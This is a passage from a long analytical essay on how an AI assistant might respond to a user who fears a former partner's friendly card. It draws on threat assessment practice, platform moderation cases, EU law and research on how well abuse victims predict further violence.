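Several of the October changes favour independent judgement. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side. That exception makes sense for a practice debate, but it's less clear what should happen when Dana asks, "Whose side are you on?" Under the new values, honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026), who plainly include Lee.

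Under the new guidance on context, the model should distinguish what the user has told it from what it has inferred, according to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German trade site KIberblick. Dana has told the model that Lee somehow knew about the move. If the model infers that Lee tracked Dana down and saves that as a fact, a month later it will treat Lee as a stalker, although Dana never claimed to know how Lee found out.

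KIberblick also gives the example of an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but checks with the user before paying a bill whose bank details have changed. The agent asks because the change would matter a lot if something were wrong, and it doesn't need to decide that anyone is a fraudster to do so. An assistant could treat Lee's knowledge of the move much the same way.

OpenAI warns, in a passage of the new text that Mowshowitz quotes, that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency by substituting its own judgement. This warning is about what people want, so it doesn't count against judging independently whether Lee is dangerous. That is a question of fact, and Dana can be wrong about it. Dana can still be the authority on what Dana wants, and may block Lee or move again however unlikely the danger is. OpenAI's example is a user who might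 regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility and help the user reflect, but the user decides. This seems like a reasonable way to begin if Dana wants to write to Lee's employer, though Lee could lose a job over the email, which also raises the question of whether the assistant should help at all.

These documents describe intentions, and OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new one. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The older newscaster examples have the same weakness.

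### A friendly card proves very little

Advocates for victims can also charge the assistant with overconfidence if it tells Dana that the card is probably harmless because it looks harmless. That conclusion also rests on thin evidence, since dangerous people can write friendly cards and some have good reason to.

A friendly card is weaker evidence that Lee is harmless than it looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before the card arrived there was a 10% chance that Lee was a threat, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that among former partners who send a card, 90% of the harmless ones and 60% of the dangerous ones make it friendly. A friendly card then multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, so the chance that Lee is a threat falls only from 10% to about 7%.

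Lee also knew about the secret move. If a dangerous ex is three times as likely as a harmless one to have found out, and this clue is independent of the card's wording, the odds triple and the chance rises to about 18%. On these numbers, Dana should be more worried after the card than before it, though Lee is still probably harmless. An assistant would be ignoring the most important clue if it told Dana "it's just a nice card", and claiming far more than it knows if it said "this is a threat". Different numbers would give different answers, and nobody has good figures for cards from former partners, which is another reason for the assistant to avoid sounding sure.

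The objection applies to an assistant that treats a lack of visible danger as proof of safety, but not to one that is honest about its uncertainty. Such an assistant might tell Dana that the wording is weak evidence either way, that Lee's knowledge of the move matters more, and that it can't tell how Lee found out. It could add that being found after a quiet move would unsettle many people, and then ask what Lee has done before. This neither contradicts Dana nor endorses the accusation, so if Dana is deluded or lying, the assistant won't have judged against Lee.

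This could become a habit of telling every user that the evidence is uncertain, which would repeat the mistake of the models in the urn game that discarded reports in the name of impartiality. The assistant should become more or less certain as the evidence changes. If Dana adds that Lee broke into the last flat, the assistant should say plainly that the card is alarming. When a user thinks a passer-by is a burglar only because of his ethnicity, the assistant should say that this is no evidence of burglary, even though the user won't like it.

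## How threat assessors handle a report

An assistant that can't tell whether Lee is dangerous still has to help Dana. Threat assessors, who work in police forces, universities and companies, start most of their cases in the same position, with one person worried about another and evidence that is so far inconclusive. An assistant that followed their example would ask what Lee has done before deciding whether Dana is right.

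### Making a threat and posing one

The US Secret Service developed threat assessment to protect presidents. In 1992 it began a five-year study of the 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949. *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* (Fein and Vossekuil, 2000) describes the results for police. None of the 43 who carried out an attack had sent the target a direct threat beforehand. Fewer than a tenth of the 83 had directly threatened the target or made a threat to the police. But two thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, often to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

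Assessors distinguish between *making* a threat and *posing* one. Fein and Vossekuil imagine a prisoner serving several life sentences who writes to a governor and threatens to kill him. The prisoner has made a threat, but he may only want a transfer to another prison or more status in his own. They also imagine someone who turns up at three of a politician's events within a few weeks, the last time with a pistol, and can't explain why. That person has threatened nobody but is much more worrying.

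Lee's card contains no threat in the ordinary sense. A bulletin by three American security agencies (NCTC, DHS and FBI, 2023) uses the term *veiled threat* for one that strongly implies violence without stating it, and a stranger wouldn't see even a veiled threat in "hope the new place is lovely". To threat assessors this matters less than it seems, because they would ask whether Lee poses a threat, and they can't tell that from the wording of one card.

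The study covered only attackers and near-attackers, so it can't show how many harmless people behave in the same ways. Its subjects had also targeted public figures. Fein and Vossekuil warn that killing a celebrity is a different kind of violence from killing a parent or a neighbour, and that a history of violence, though often a good general predictor, may not predict attacks on public figures. So we can't assume from this study that dangerous former partners rarely make threats.

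### If Dana's report reached a threat assessment unit

The U.S. Secret Service's *Behavioral Threat Assessment Units* (2024) is a guide for state and local police who want to set up their own threat assessment teams. Suppose Dana reports the card to one of these teams.

The person who takes the report checks first for an immediate threat to life. If Lee were outside the door, officers would go there straight away, and any assessment would wait until Dana was safe. If there is no emergency, the team decides whether it can act on the report. It may close the case if the report is a prank or offers no way to learn more, but it should be able to defend that decision. It keeps a record in case Lee's name comes up again.

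Otherwise the team opens a preliminary inquiry. It might interview Dana, Lee and someone who knows Lee well, check for a criminal record, and read Lee's public posts. This may be enough to close the case. If not, the team does a full assessment, with many more interviews and records from places such as Lee's work and the courts. The Secret Service wants information from several parts of a person's life because people behave differently in each, and because official records can leave out most of what happened. Its example is a man who has stalked and harassed women for years but whose police record shows a single trespassing charge.

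The team then weighs what it has found. One method is *structured professional judgement*, in which a trained person works through a fixed list of factors and forms an overall view, rather than relying on instinct or a formula. The Secret Service doesn't use tools of this kind, though it accepts that local teams may. Its assessors consider twenty themes, including recent setbacks, past violence, stalking, fixations, changes in behaviour and access to weapons. It warns that the themes are not a checklist and that no single theme predicts violence.

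One of the twenty is whether the person has alarmed other people, especially if those people fear for their safety. Dana's fear would therefore count as evidence about Lee. It would count for more if Lee's sister or a colleague were also afraid, because the fear and the accusation both come from Dana.

Assessors act before they reach a final judgement. The Secret Service tells teams to step in as soon as they see something useful to do, and says they may offer support even when the person poses no apparent risk. Much of the help goes to the person suspected. For example, the Secret Service suggests an employment programme and treatment for a man who has threatened violence, lost his job and is dependent on alcohol. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, quotes earlier Secret Service guidance that school staff can handle the vast majority of the reports they are likely to receive with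 school or community resources.

Some teams also consider what the frightened person needs, whether or not the other person is dangerous. *Summary of Key BTAM Concepts* (2024), from Virginia's Department of Criminal Justice Services, gives a case the lowest priority only if the subject poses no threat and the target doesn't need the team's help. So Dana might still get help even if the team decided that Lee posed no threat.

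Assessors also worry about making things worse. In *Applying Counterterrorism Tools to Prevent Acts of Targeted Violence*, a Police Chief Magazine article about the work of an FBI threat assessment centre, John Wyman warns that expelling a student or firing an employee may be necessary but can increase the danger later. This fits the Secret Service study, in which more than half of the subjects had been through a major upheaval in the year before they acted. It gives Dana another reason to hesitate before writing to Lee's employer, because if Lee is dangerous, losing a job could make Lee more so.

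Finally, someone has to keep the case under review. Fein and Vossekuil advise closing a case only when the investigator can say why the person once seemed dangerous, what has changed and why the danger is unlikely to return. In HSToday's *From Counterterrorism to Targeted Violence Prevention*, a former head of the FBI's Behavioral Analysis Unit adds that someone must remain responsible for a case as it passes between agencies.

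### Why assessors neither believe nor dismiss the person who reports

Assessors know that the person who reports may be the dangerous one. Fein and Vossekuil describe a threatening letter to a judge that was signed by one prisoner but may have been written by another to get him into trouble. In another example, a "concerned citizen" calls the police about a woman who has insulted the mayor and bought a gun, but the caller may be a disgruntled employee who wants officers to embarrass her. They tell investigators to find out whether the person reported is really a victim and the informant is "the true threat". An abusive Dana would be such an informant.

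Threat assessors don't treat every informant as a suspect. Much of what investigators first hear looks fairly harmless, and Fein and Vossekuil think it reasonable to presume at that stage that the person under investigation poses no threat. The investigator then looks for evidence against that presumption. If the person has acted on an unusual interest, for instance by going to the target's home, the case becomes more serious. If the person has also sought or used a weapon, the investigator presumes the person is a threat and looks for evidence that the person is not.

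This approach is useful in Lee's case. If the card is the only evidence, the assistant should presume that Lee's conduct is harmless but still look for reasons to abandon that presumption. The case moves up a level if Lee searched for Dana's new address, because Lee has then acted on an interest that Dana tried to escape, but not if Dana's mother passed on the address without being asked. Presuming that Lee's conduct is harmless doesn't require the assistant to presume anything about Dana's honesty.

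Assessors prefer facts to opinions, whoever offers them. Fein and Vossekuil say it is rarely useful to ask a relative whether someone is "the type of person" who would attack the mayor. It is better to ask what the relative saw or heard and then to look for a receipt, a letter or another witness. The case of Alice Ruggles supports the same advice. (Whether victims can predict their own danger is a separate question, with research of its own.)

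Fein and Vossekuil recommend "respectful skepticism" toward people who may be deluded. They suggest that the investigator say something like "I haven't had that experience, but I'm very interested in what you believe." Pretending to agree could reinforce the delusion, while dismissing it as crazy could end the conversation before the investigator learns whether the person has bought a gun or worked out where the target lives. Their advice is for interviews with the person under investigation, but it suits Dana too, since a deluded Dana might be planning to confront Lee, and an assistant that only offers reassurance may never hear about the plan.

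### Behaviour, not identity

If a user suspects a passer-by of burglary because of the man's ethnicity, an assessor will ask what the man did. The attackers in the Secret Service study fitted no demographic profile. They were men and women aged 16 to 73, and almost half had been to college.

American rules on suspicious activity reports formalise the principle. Local police send these reports about possible terrorism links to regional intelligence offices called fusion centres. Analysts there check whether the conduct matches one of 16 defined behaviours before they share it with the FBI, according to Courthouse News. A 2009 memo from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence defines suspicious activity as "observed behavior reasonably indicative of pre-operational planning" for terrorism or other crime. Race, ethnicity, national origin and religion can't be grounds for suspicion,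 except as part of a specific suspect's description. The government issued an updated standard in 2023. For the public, DHS's *If You See Something Say Something Campaign Information Packet* adds gender, sexual orientation and gender identity to the factors that "are not suspicious".

An assistant can apply the same test to a suspected burglar, though burglary isn't terrorism. The Delaware Department of Safety and Homeland Security's *See Something, Say Something* asks people to report who, what, when, where and why. A user who saw the man trying car doors at two in the morning has something worth telling the police, but a user who can only say what the man looks like does not.

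The exception for descriptions is narrow. If a neighbour saw a burglar last night, the burglar's apparent ethnicity may help the police to recognise him. But archived Department of Justice guidance warns that such information is more likely to be untrustworthy on its own, and requires federal officers to have details such as place, time and method before using it. A report that someone of that ethnicity broke in last year would not justify suspecting every man who shares it.

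However, a rule about behaviour doesn't guarantee fair treatment. The five plaintiffs in the Ninth Circuit's *Gill v. DOJ* (2019) were US citizens who had been the subjects of suspicious activity reports but had not been charged with a crime. The ACLU, the civil liberties group behind the lawsuit, says in its own *Gill v. DOJ* that all five had behaved lawfully and that the programme encourages racial and religious profiling. The court upheld the standard, but it ruled on whether the government had adopted it lawfully, not on the quality of the reports.

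Prejudice can also affect which behaviour people notice. A user who already distrusts a neighbour may think he is "looking into cars" when they would assume anyone else doing the same thing was just walking past. The assistant could ask whether the behaviour would seem odd from another neighbour, though it would have to take the user's word.

### How accurate the professionals are

Assessors have detailed procedures, but the evidence that they reach the right answer is limited. The Secret Service guide gives no accuracy figures. It advises teams that want a structured tool to choose one shown to be reliable and valid for targeted violence specifically. This is sensible, since a tool that predicts bar fights might be useless for stalking. The guide also warns police leaders that success may be hard to measure. If a team intervenes and Lee never hurts anyone, nobody can be sure whether the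 team prevented an attack or Lee was always harmless.

Violence is rare, which makes it harder to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team assesses 1,000 people, 20 of whom would become violent without intervention. Its tool flags 80% of the dangerous people and 20% of the harmless ones. That means it flags 16 dangerous people and 196 harmless ones, so only about one flagged person in thirteen is dangerous. It also clears 788 people, four of them wrongly. A flag from this tool would justify asking more questions about Lee, but it would be a poor reason to tell anyone that Lee is violent.

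Assessors sometimes reply that they don't try to predict violence, which seems only partly right. The Secret Service says its method "is not prediction" and aims instead to deal with whatever is driving someone towards violence. But a team still has to judge whether Lee poses a risk before it decides how much to intervene, and Fein and Vossekuil acknowledged that an investigation is partly an effort to predict specific future violence. The reply does make sense for easy, helpful steps. A team that helps a man find treatment for alcohol dependency has probably done some good even if he was never going to hurt anybody.

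Critics also point out that the warning signs are common. In a court case covered by the Star Tribune's *FBI ‘threat assessment’ teams around Minnesota*, a defence lawyer suggested to an FBI witness that "probably 100 percent of us have grievances". She answered that assessors look at the whole picture, not only the grievance. Her answer is fair, but it doesn't establish how often their assessments are right. Researchers are also still working out which reports deserve attention first. A team at the University of Nebraska at Omaha has planned a study of which features of suspicious activity reports predict outcomes.

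The method therefore has modest support. It draws on long experience and a careful study of past attackers, and it discourages some obvious mistakes, such as relying on whether someone has made a threat. But this does not show that a professional could reliably tell from Dana's account whether Lee is dangerous, and an assistant would have less information.

### What an assistant can borrow

The assistant can start with the assessor's question about urgency. If Lee is at the door or on the way, Dana should call the emergency services, and the history can wait. Otherwise it can ask about the following:

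- *What happened before the card?* Dates and exact words are more useful than "Lee was always controlling".
- *What has changed?* A card from someone who sends one every year differs from a first card after eight months of silence. Lee may also have just lost a job or received court papers.
- *How could Lee know the address?* Dana can look at the postmark, ask relatives, and check for a shared phone account or an old tablet that still shows Dana's location. None of this involves contacting Lee.
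- *What else might explain it?* Someone other than Lee could even have written the card.

The assistant should explain why it is asking and give basic safety advice without waiting for Dana's answers, partly because a frightened person may feel interrogated. (OpenAI also discourages its models from questioning users merely to decide whether to refuse.) Another question worth asking is what Dana plans to do next. The answer matters whether Dana is frightened, deluded or abusive, and the assistant can ask without knowing which.

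The assistant can't do most of what comes next. It can't interview Lee, find out what led to an old trespassing charge, or follow up next month unless Dana comes back. Wyman writes that a first report is often just one person's perspective, and that the threat becomes clear only as investigators gather more information, but an assistant may get little information beyond the first report.

An agent with web access could fill some of the gaps by searching court records or reading Lee's public posts. But a police team doing this has legal powers and limits and is supposed to protect everyone, including Lee, while an agent doing it for Dana is working for one of the two people in the dispute.

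So an assistant can keep an open mind about Lee, but it usually can't investigate enough to close the case, as an assessor could. It can help Dana turn the answers into a short, dated account that separates what Dana saw from what Dana suspects, and take it to the police or a victims' service. The people there can hear from others and may already know Lee's name. They can also make mistakes, as the police did with Alice Ruggles, so Dana shouldn't have to wait for their conclusion before changing the locks.

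## How content moderators handle reports, and one rule for all who send them

A threat assessment team can spend weeks on Dana and Lee, but an assistant answers Dana in seconds. It also answers everyone else who asks about a friendly card from a former partner. Some of these people fled violence, some are mistaken or deluded, and some are abusers. If they all describe the card in the same words, the assistant can't give each of them the right answer because it can't tell them apart.

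On the fourth view, the assistant's reply to Dana is in effect a rule for everyone who sends the same message, even if nobody meant to write one. The company that trains the assistant should therefore worry less about whether Dana is right and more about what would happen if everyone got that reply.

Replies vary a little from one attempt to the next, but this doesn't affect the argument. People who give the assistant the same information form one group, and random differences between the replies they get have nothing to do with who is telling the truth. If Dana adds that Lee broke into the last flat, Dana joins a smaller group, which the assistant can treat differently. An assistant that remembers two years of Dana's chats also has more to go on than one that sees only the card.

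Social media platforms have worked like this for years, since they can't investigate every report as a detective would.

### When Meta takes the target's word

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removes some posts only if the person they are about complains. Under its *Bullying and Harassment* policy, private adults "who must self-report" can have targeted swearing, claims about their love life, and even "neutral or positive physical descriptions" taken down. So a post saying that a woman looked lovely on the train this morning could come down if she reported it. She might mind such a post if it came from someone like the blocked ex-partner who wrote about a purple jumper in a bank transfer.

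Meta explains that self-reporting "helps us understand that the person targeted feels bullied or harassed". Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* adds that bullying is "highly personal by nature", which makes it harder for software to find. Two friends, for example, may enjoy insulting each other.

Deference works well here because the target knows better than anyone whether the attention is welcome. Meta can remove the post without deciding that the poster is dangerous or even meant any harm, and the poster loses only that post. An assistant can likewise defer to Dana about whether to block Lee.

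Meta requires more evidence before it treats a harmless-looking message as a threat. Under its *Violence and incitement* policy, it removes "coded statements where the method of violence is not clearly articulated" only when it finds both a threat signal and a context signal. One threat signal is "implying knowledge of a person's residential address". The context signal can be local expertise suggesting that violence may be imminent, or a report from the target or the target's representative. According to Meta's *Content Targeting Human Rights Defender in Peru*, that representative may come from a local NGO.

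Suppose Lee had posted the birthday greeting on Facebook and mentioned Dana's new street. The street name could count as the threat signal and Dana's report as the context signal. A specialist team at Meta would still have to judge whether the greeting was a coded threat, but the friendly wording wouldn't be enough to dismiss the report.

### A song that the police called a threat

The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) decision concerns a case where Meta relied too heavily on whoever made the report. The Board is an outside panel whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta. Drill is a kind of rap popular among young Black people in London, and its performers often boast about violence that may not have happened. In January 2022 an Instagram account that promotes British music posted 21 seconds of "Secrets Not Safe", a drill track by Chinx (OS). The Metropolitan Police emailed Meta,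 asked it to review every post containing the track, and warned that the track could provoke revenge attacks between gangs. Meta's specialists decided that the lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017. They took the police's warning as the context signal and removed the clip as a veiled threat.

The user appealed, which Meta's procedures should not have allowed. An ordinary reviewer, who didn't have the information from the police, saw nothing wrong with the clip and restored it. Eight days later, after a second police request, Meta's specialists took it down again.

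The Board overturned the removal. It agreed that the lyrics referred to a real shooting, but thought that mentioning it five years later couldn't show a present danger without further evidence. Nobody had shown that earlier lyrics had led to violence, and no target of the supposed threat had reported feeling endangered. Boasting is normal in drill, so it was weak evidence of intent. The Board also objected to the procedure, because the police had both reported the song and supplied the context that made it look dangerous. Meta says it reaches its own conclusions about police requests, but the Board thought Meta's "say-so is not enough".

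Meta also seems to have misunderstood some of the slang. It took "mash" to mean cannabis, while the Board's experts took it to mean a gun. If Meta found a threat in lyrics it had misread, the police's account probably influenced its decision more than the lyrics did.

The Board wanted specific evidence of how the song would cause harm. It didn't conclude that Meta should ignore the police, who may have local knowledge that Meta lacks, and it admitted that reasonable people might disagree about the case.

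Dana's position is similar to that of the police, because Dana both reports the card and explains why it is sinister. But Dana is also the person the card supposedly threatens, and the Board listed a report from such a person among the evidence it would have liked to see. Its reasoning therefore gives Dana's fear some weight, but the assistant still has to ask what Lee has done.

The case also shows how one judgement can decide what happens to many other posts. After the first police request, Meta removed 52 other posts containing the track. It then added the clip to a bank of forbidden material, and its software removed matching posts another 112 times. The removal from Chinx (OS)'s own account took him over the limit for violations, so Meta disabled the account and later permanently deleted it. Applying one decision to every copy is quick when the decision is right, but Meta was wrong about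 the song and so repeated its mistake more than 160 times.

A rule that treats every report alike can still have unfair results if the reports are skewed. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the police asked platforms to review or remove content 992 times, according to figures they corrected in January 2023. Every request concerned drill music, and 879 led to removals. An assistant has the same problem when users are worried about burglars, because they tell it only about the passers-by they find suspicious.

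Meta has also made the opposite mistake. In a later case, an ordinary user reported a post targeting a human rights defender in Peru, and Meta found no violation. The Oversight Board unanimously found a veiled threat. By then, a better-informed reporter had got Meta to look again and disable the account. That report came from one of Meta's "Trusted Partners", a network of NGOs, humanitarian agencies and researchers.

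### False reports and how platforms limit them

Some people report others to silence them. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes a network in Vietnam that filed hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of false complaints against activists and other critics of the government. According to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*, the operators also posed as their targets and then reported the real accounts as fake. Dismislab's *Send. Unsent. Suspended* describes five Bangladeshi journalists and activists whose Facebook accounts Meta suspended in May 2026, apparently because political opponents had abused the reporting system.

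These campaigns make it hard to know how to interpret a large number of reports. In the drill case, the Board remarked that nobody had reported the clip through Meta's tools, whereas almost 400 reports had come in about a cartoon comparing ethnic Serbs to rats, which suggested that people in the region understood the cartoon's meaning. That inference is sensible if people reported the cartoon independently, but if one group organised all the reports, they provide little more evidence than a single report would.

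The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, contains several protections against bad reports. A platform's reporting form must let people explain why they think the content is illegal and say exactly where it is (Council of the European Union, 2022). In most cases, the form also asks for the sender's name, email address, and a statement that they honestly believe the report is accurate.

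Article 22 requires platforms to give priority to reports from organisations known as *trusted flaggers*. To qualify, an organisation must show a national regulator that it has relevant expertise, is independent of the platforms, and reports carefully and objectively. It can lose the status if it sends too many poor reports. By May 2026 there were more than 70 trusted flaggers, including Someturva, which specialises in online harassment, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft trusted flaggers guidelines* (2026). Platforms must still check for themselves whether the content these organisations report is illegal.

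Platforms and other organisations have also run their own trusted-flagger schemes. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) summarises research that found 47 voluntary schemes, which often chose their members by reputation. The police presumably had a good reputation with Meta too, but they were still wrong about the song.

Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to stop processing reports for a while from anyone who frequently sends "manifestly unfounded" ones. Someone who sends a single mistaken report out of fear is not penalized. The platform must consider how many unfounded reports the person sent, what share of their reports these were, how serious the misuse was and, if it can tell, what the person intended.

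An assistant would struggle to copy it. Even if it remembers that Dana has also accused a landlord, a sister and a dentist, it seldom learns which accusations were false, and some people do have both a violent ex and a bad landlord. Someone who is banned, or who dislikes the first answer, may be able to start again with a new account. An assistant also can't usually tell whether a message comes from a domestic violence adviser or from someone pretending to be one, so it has no equivalent of a trusted flagger unless the company checks people's credentials.

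### Nextdoor's form

Platforms can also improve reports before anybody sends them. Some users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, were posting warnings about people because of their race. In August 2016 the company announced a new form for posts about crime and safety (Nextdoor, 2016). Users go through several steps and are told to leave race aside and ask themselves "is what I saw actually suspicious". If they mention race, they must also give other distinguishing details. MPR News' *Social network Nextdoor moves to block racial profiling online* (2016) reports that the pilot version required two, such as a crew cut and Nike trainers, so that a warning wouldn't cast suspicion on every dark-skinned man in the area.

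Nextdoor says the best version of the form reduced posts containing racial profiling, as the company defines it, by 75% in its test markets. A user could also meet the form's requirement by mentioning a pair of trainers in a prejudiced post, which would add detail without giving any reason for the suspicion. Still, the form gets users to think about what they saw, much as a threat assessor's questions would.

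The form may also have put off people with something useful to say. The Daily Dot reports that users abandoned 50% more posts in the tests. The same article quotes Nextdoor's chief executive saying that "less than one percent of one percent" of posts contained racial profiling. If he was right, nearly all the extra abandoned posts contained none. Some were probably trivial, but others may have been useful, such as a report of a man trying car doors. An assistant that asks a frightened user five questions before helping could put people off in the same way.

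### Working out when to help

The earlier calculation about unequal stakes also works for a rule, if *p* is now the share of senders who face a real threat rather than the chance that Lee is dangerous. With *B* for the benefit of helping when the threat is real and *H* for the harm when it isn't, helping everyone does more good than harm when

*p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*).

For a safety plan, we can use invented values of 10 for *B* and 0.1 for *H*, which put the threshold at 0.1/10.1, or about 1%. If 1,000 people ask and only 20 of them are in danger, giving everyone the plan does 200 units of good and 98 of harm, so the assistant should help them all. Someone who worries more about feeding delusions might raise *H* to 1, which would raise the threshold to about 9%.

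A warning to Lee's employer, by contrast, does little to stop a violent person and could get an innocent one fired, so let *B* be 2 and *H* be 8. The threshold is then 8/10, or 80%. If half of the 1,000 people are right, the letters do 1,000 units of good and 4,000 of harm.

Nobody needs to know *p* exactly to use these results. On these numbers, anyone who thinks that *p* is somewhere between 1% and 80% should support the safety plan and oppose the letter. (The real values of *p* are a matter for evidence, and the other things Dana might ask for would each need their own estimates.)

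The formula is easy to misuse, though, partly because *H* is an average over everyone whose suspicion is unfounded, and a few people can dominate it. If only one in a hundred of them would use Lee's address to attack Lee, but the harm of an attack would be 1,000, those attacks alone add 10 to *H*.

The rule can also change who asks. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 people who want a letter to an employer are right, so *p* is 90% and the assistant writes the letters. Abusers learn of this, and 200 of them start sending the same message. Now only 900 of 1,200 people are right, so *p* falls to 75% and the letters do more harm than good. Content moderators face this problem constantly, because people who want to abuse a reporting system study how it works.

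Some people will also object to weighing benefits against harms. At 90%, a hundred innocent people risk losing their jobs so that 900 others can be slightly safer, and those hundred never agreed to the exchange. One reply is to give harm to the innocent more weight. Counting it five times as much raises the threshold for the letter from 80% to about 95%. But people who think it's wrong to accuse someone to their employer without hearing from them won't accept any threshold, and the formula gives them no reason to.

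### If the rule fails Dana

If Dana asks for something with a threshold of 30%, and only 20% of the people who send Dana's message are in danger, the rule is to refuse. Refusing works out best on average, but that won't be much comfort to Dana, who may well be one of the 20%.

Platforms fail individuals too, even when their overall figures look good. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people produced in a quarter. But 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The figure also doesn't measure how often a removal is a mistake, because it is a share of everything people posted, most of which Meta never removed.

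Defenders of the rule can reply that people should be able to appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post must tell the person who posted it why. It should reveal who reported the post only if this is strictly necessary, which matters if the reporter is hiding from that person. Both the poster and the reporter can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months, and the platform can't leave the outcome entirely to software. Either of them can then go to an outside body, although its decision isn't binding. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, takes disputes about content that platforms left up as well as content they removed, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

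The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. In the first half of 2025, outside bodies overturned 52% of the decisions in the cases they closed. People are probably more likely to appeal when they have a good case, so these rates don't apply to all moderation decisions.

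An assistant gives Dana a faster but weaker form of review. Dana can object at once and explain what the assistant missed, but the same model usually reviews its own answer, and it may change that answer because Dana insists, without any new information about Lee.

Lee can't appeal. Nobody tells Lee about the conversation or asks for Lee's side, and the right to appeal under the Digital Services Act covers decisions about content and accounts, not what an assistant told Dana. A mistake is therefore less likely to come to light than on a platform, which is a reason to set *H* higher for an assistant when the help is directed against Lee.

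The other reply is that Dana can supply more facts. A rule can begin with a question instead of giving every sender the same answer. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 senders are in danger, and the assistant asks them all whether the former partner has ever hurt or threatened them. If 80% of those in danger say yes, along with 10% of the others, some of whom are lying, then 240 people say yes and 160 of them are in danger, so *p* for this group is now 67%. Among the 760 who say no, 40 are in danger, or about 5%. If Dana said yes, the request with the 30% threshold would now succeed. The assistant would still give both groups a safety plan and still wouldn't write to the employer for either.

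## How often such suspicions are right

Whether the assistant should help with Dana's riskier requests depends partly on how many of the people who send Dana's message are in danger. Nobody seems to have measured this for people who show a chatbot a friendly card, but researchers have studied related questions, including how well abused women predict further violence and how many people who say they are being stalked are mistaken.

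### How well abused women predict more violence

For *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (2005), Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues interviewed 1,307 women in New York and Los Angeles whose partners or former partners had abused them. Nearly half were applying to family courts for protection orders. Most of the others were victims in emergency calls to the police or were living in shelters. Each woman rated, from 1 to 10, how likely the man was to abuse her physically in the next year. Interviewers reached 782 of them again, mostly six months to a year later, and asked what had happened.

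Of the women who had rated their risk at 6 or more, 39% had suffered another assault, compared with 23% of those who had rated it at 4 or less. So the women knew something about their own danger, but a high rating was far from conclusive. About 56% of the women who suffered an assault had given a high rating, as had 41% of those who didn't. The women who suffered an assault were therefore about 1.35 times as likely to have given a high rating. This figure is called the *likelihood ratio*, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the ratings had no predictive value.

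Most of the formal methods that Roehl and colleagues tested did worse than the women's own ratings. To compare them, we can take one woman who was assaulted and one who wasn't, and check how often a method gave the first woman the higher score. Guessing would get this right half the time. The best of the four formal methods, the 20-question Danger Assessment, got it right about 64% of the time, and the women's own ratings about 60%. The other three did no better than guessing when the outcome was any assault, however minor. They did better on severe assaults, especially once the researchers allowed for what the women had done to protect themselves.

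About three in five of the women who gave high ratings reported no new assault, but these weren't necessarily all false alarms. Women who gave high ratings were more likely than those who gave low ones to go somewhere the man couldn't find them (36% versus 24%), so some may have prevented the attack they predicted. They had also rated their risk over a whole year, but some had their second interview after only six months. Only 16% of all the women in the second round reported no abuse of any kind, including insults.

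Police records would have made the women look much less accurate, because only 18% of the new assaults they reported appeared in arrest records. An agent that searches for Lee's name and finds no arrests has therefore learned very little.

Some other studies have found victims' judgement more accurate. Weisz, Tolman and Saunders followed 177 women who had suffered severe domestic violence. According to the University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse*, nearly all the women who predicted no further violence were right four months later, as were a majority of those who strongly predicted more. A prediction of safety is more likely to hold for four months than for a year, which may explain part of the difference. The women's predictions also improved on predictions from established risk factors alone, and Tolman concluded that a prediction of danger "must be taken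 seriously, even when other markers fail to identify a risk".

*Assessing risk for severe domestic violence and related homicides perpetrated by partners* reports the same kind of score for 143 women in India who rated their own future risk. Their ratings scored 74%, against 80% for a version of the Danger Assessment adapted for India. The questionnaire scored 68%, lower than the women's ratings, when the researchers counted the risk factors without giving the serious ones more weight. *Predicting Levels of Abuse and Reassault Among Batterer Program Participants*, which concerns men sent to programmes for abusers, recommends that women's appraisals of risk "be obtained and heeded". It adds that high-risk men are hard to identify by type.

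So it would be a mistake to ignore what a victim expects. But every woman in the American studies had already suffered abuse, and the question was whether it would happen again. About a third of the women Roehl and colleagues re-interviewed suffered a new assault, which must be far above the rate for former partners in general. The studies are a reasonable guide if Dana fled violence, but they don't test the different kind of judgement Dana is making if Lee has never done anything alarming.

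### Victims who underestimate the danger

Victims also underestimate their danger. Campbell (2004) discusses 456 women in the United States whom a partner or former partner had killed or almost killed. Only about half had accurately perceived their risk of being killed. *Assessing Risk Factors for Intimate Partner Homicide*, by Campbell, Webster and colleagues, likewise reports that almost half of the murdered women hadn't recognised how much danger they were in.

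Campbell adds that women were unlikely to overestimate their risk. The women who were killed or nearly killed can't be evidence for this claim, since none of them could have overestimated the danger by much. The evidence has to come from women who were not attacked. Roehl and colleagues interviewed many women who had expected an assault and didn't report one. Some of them were probably too pessimistic, even allowing for those who hid.

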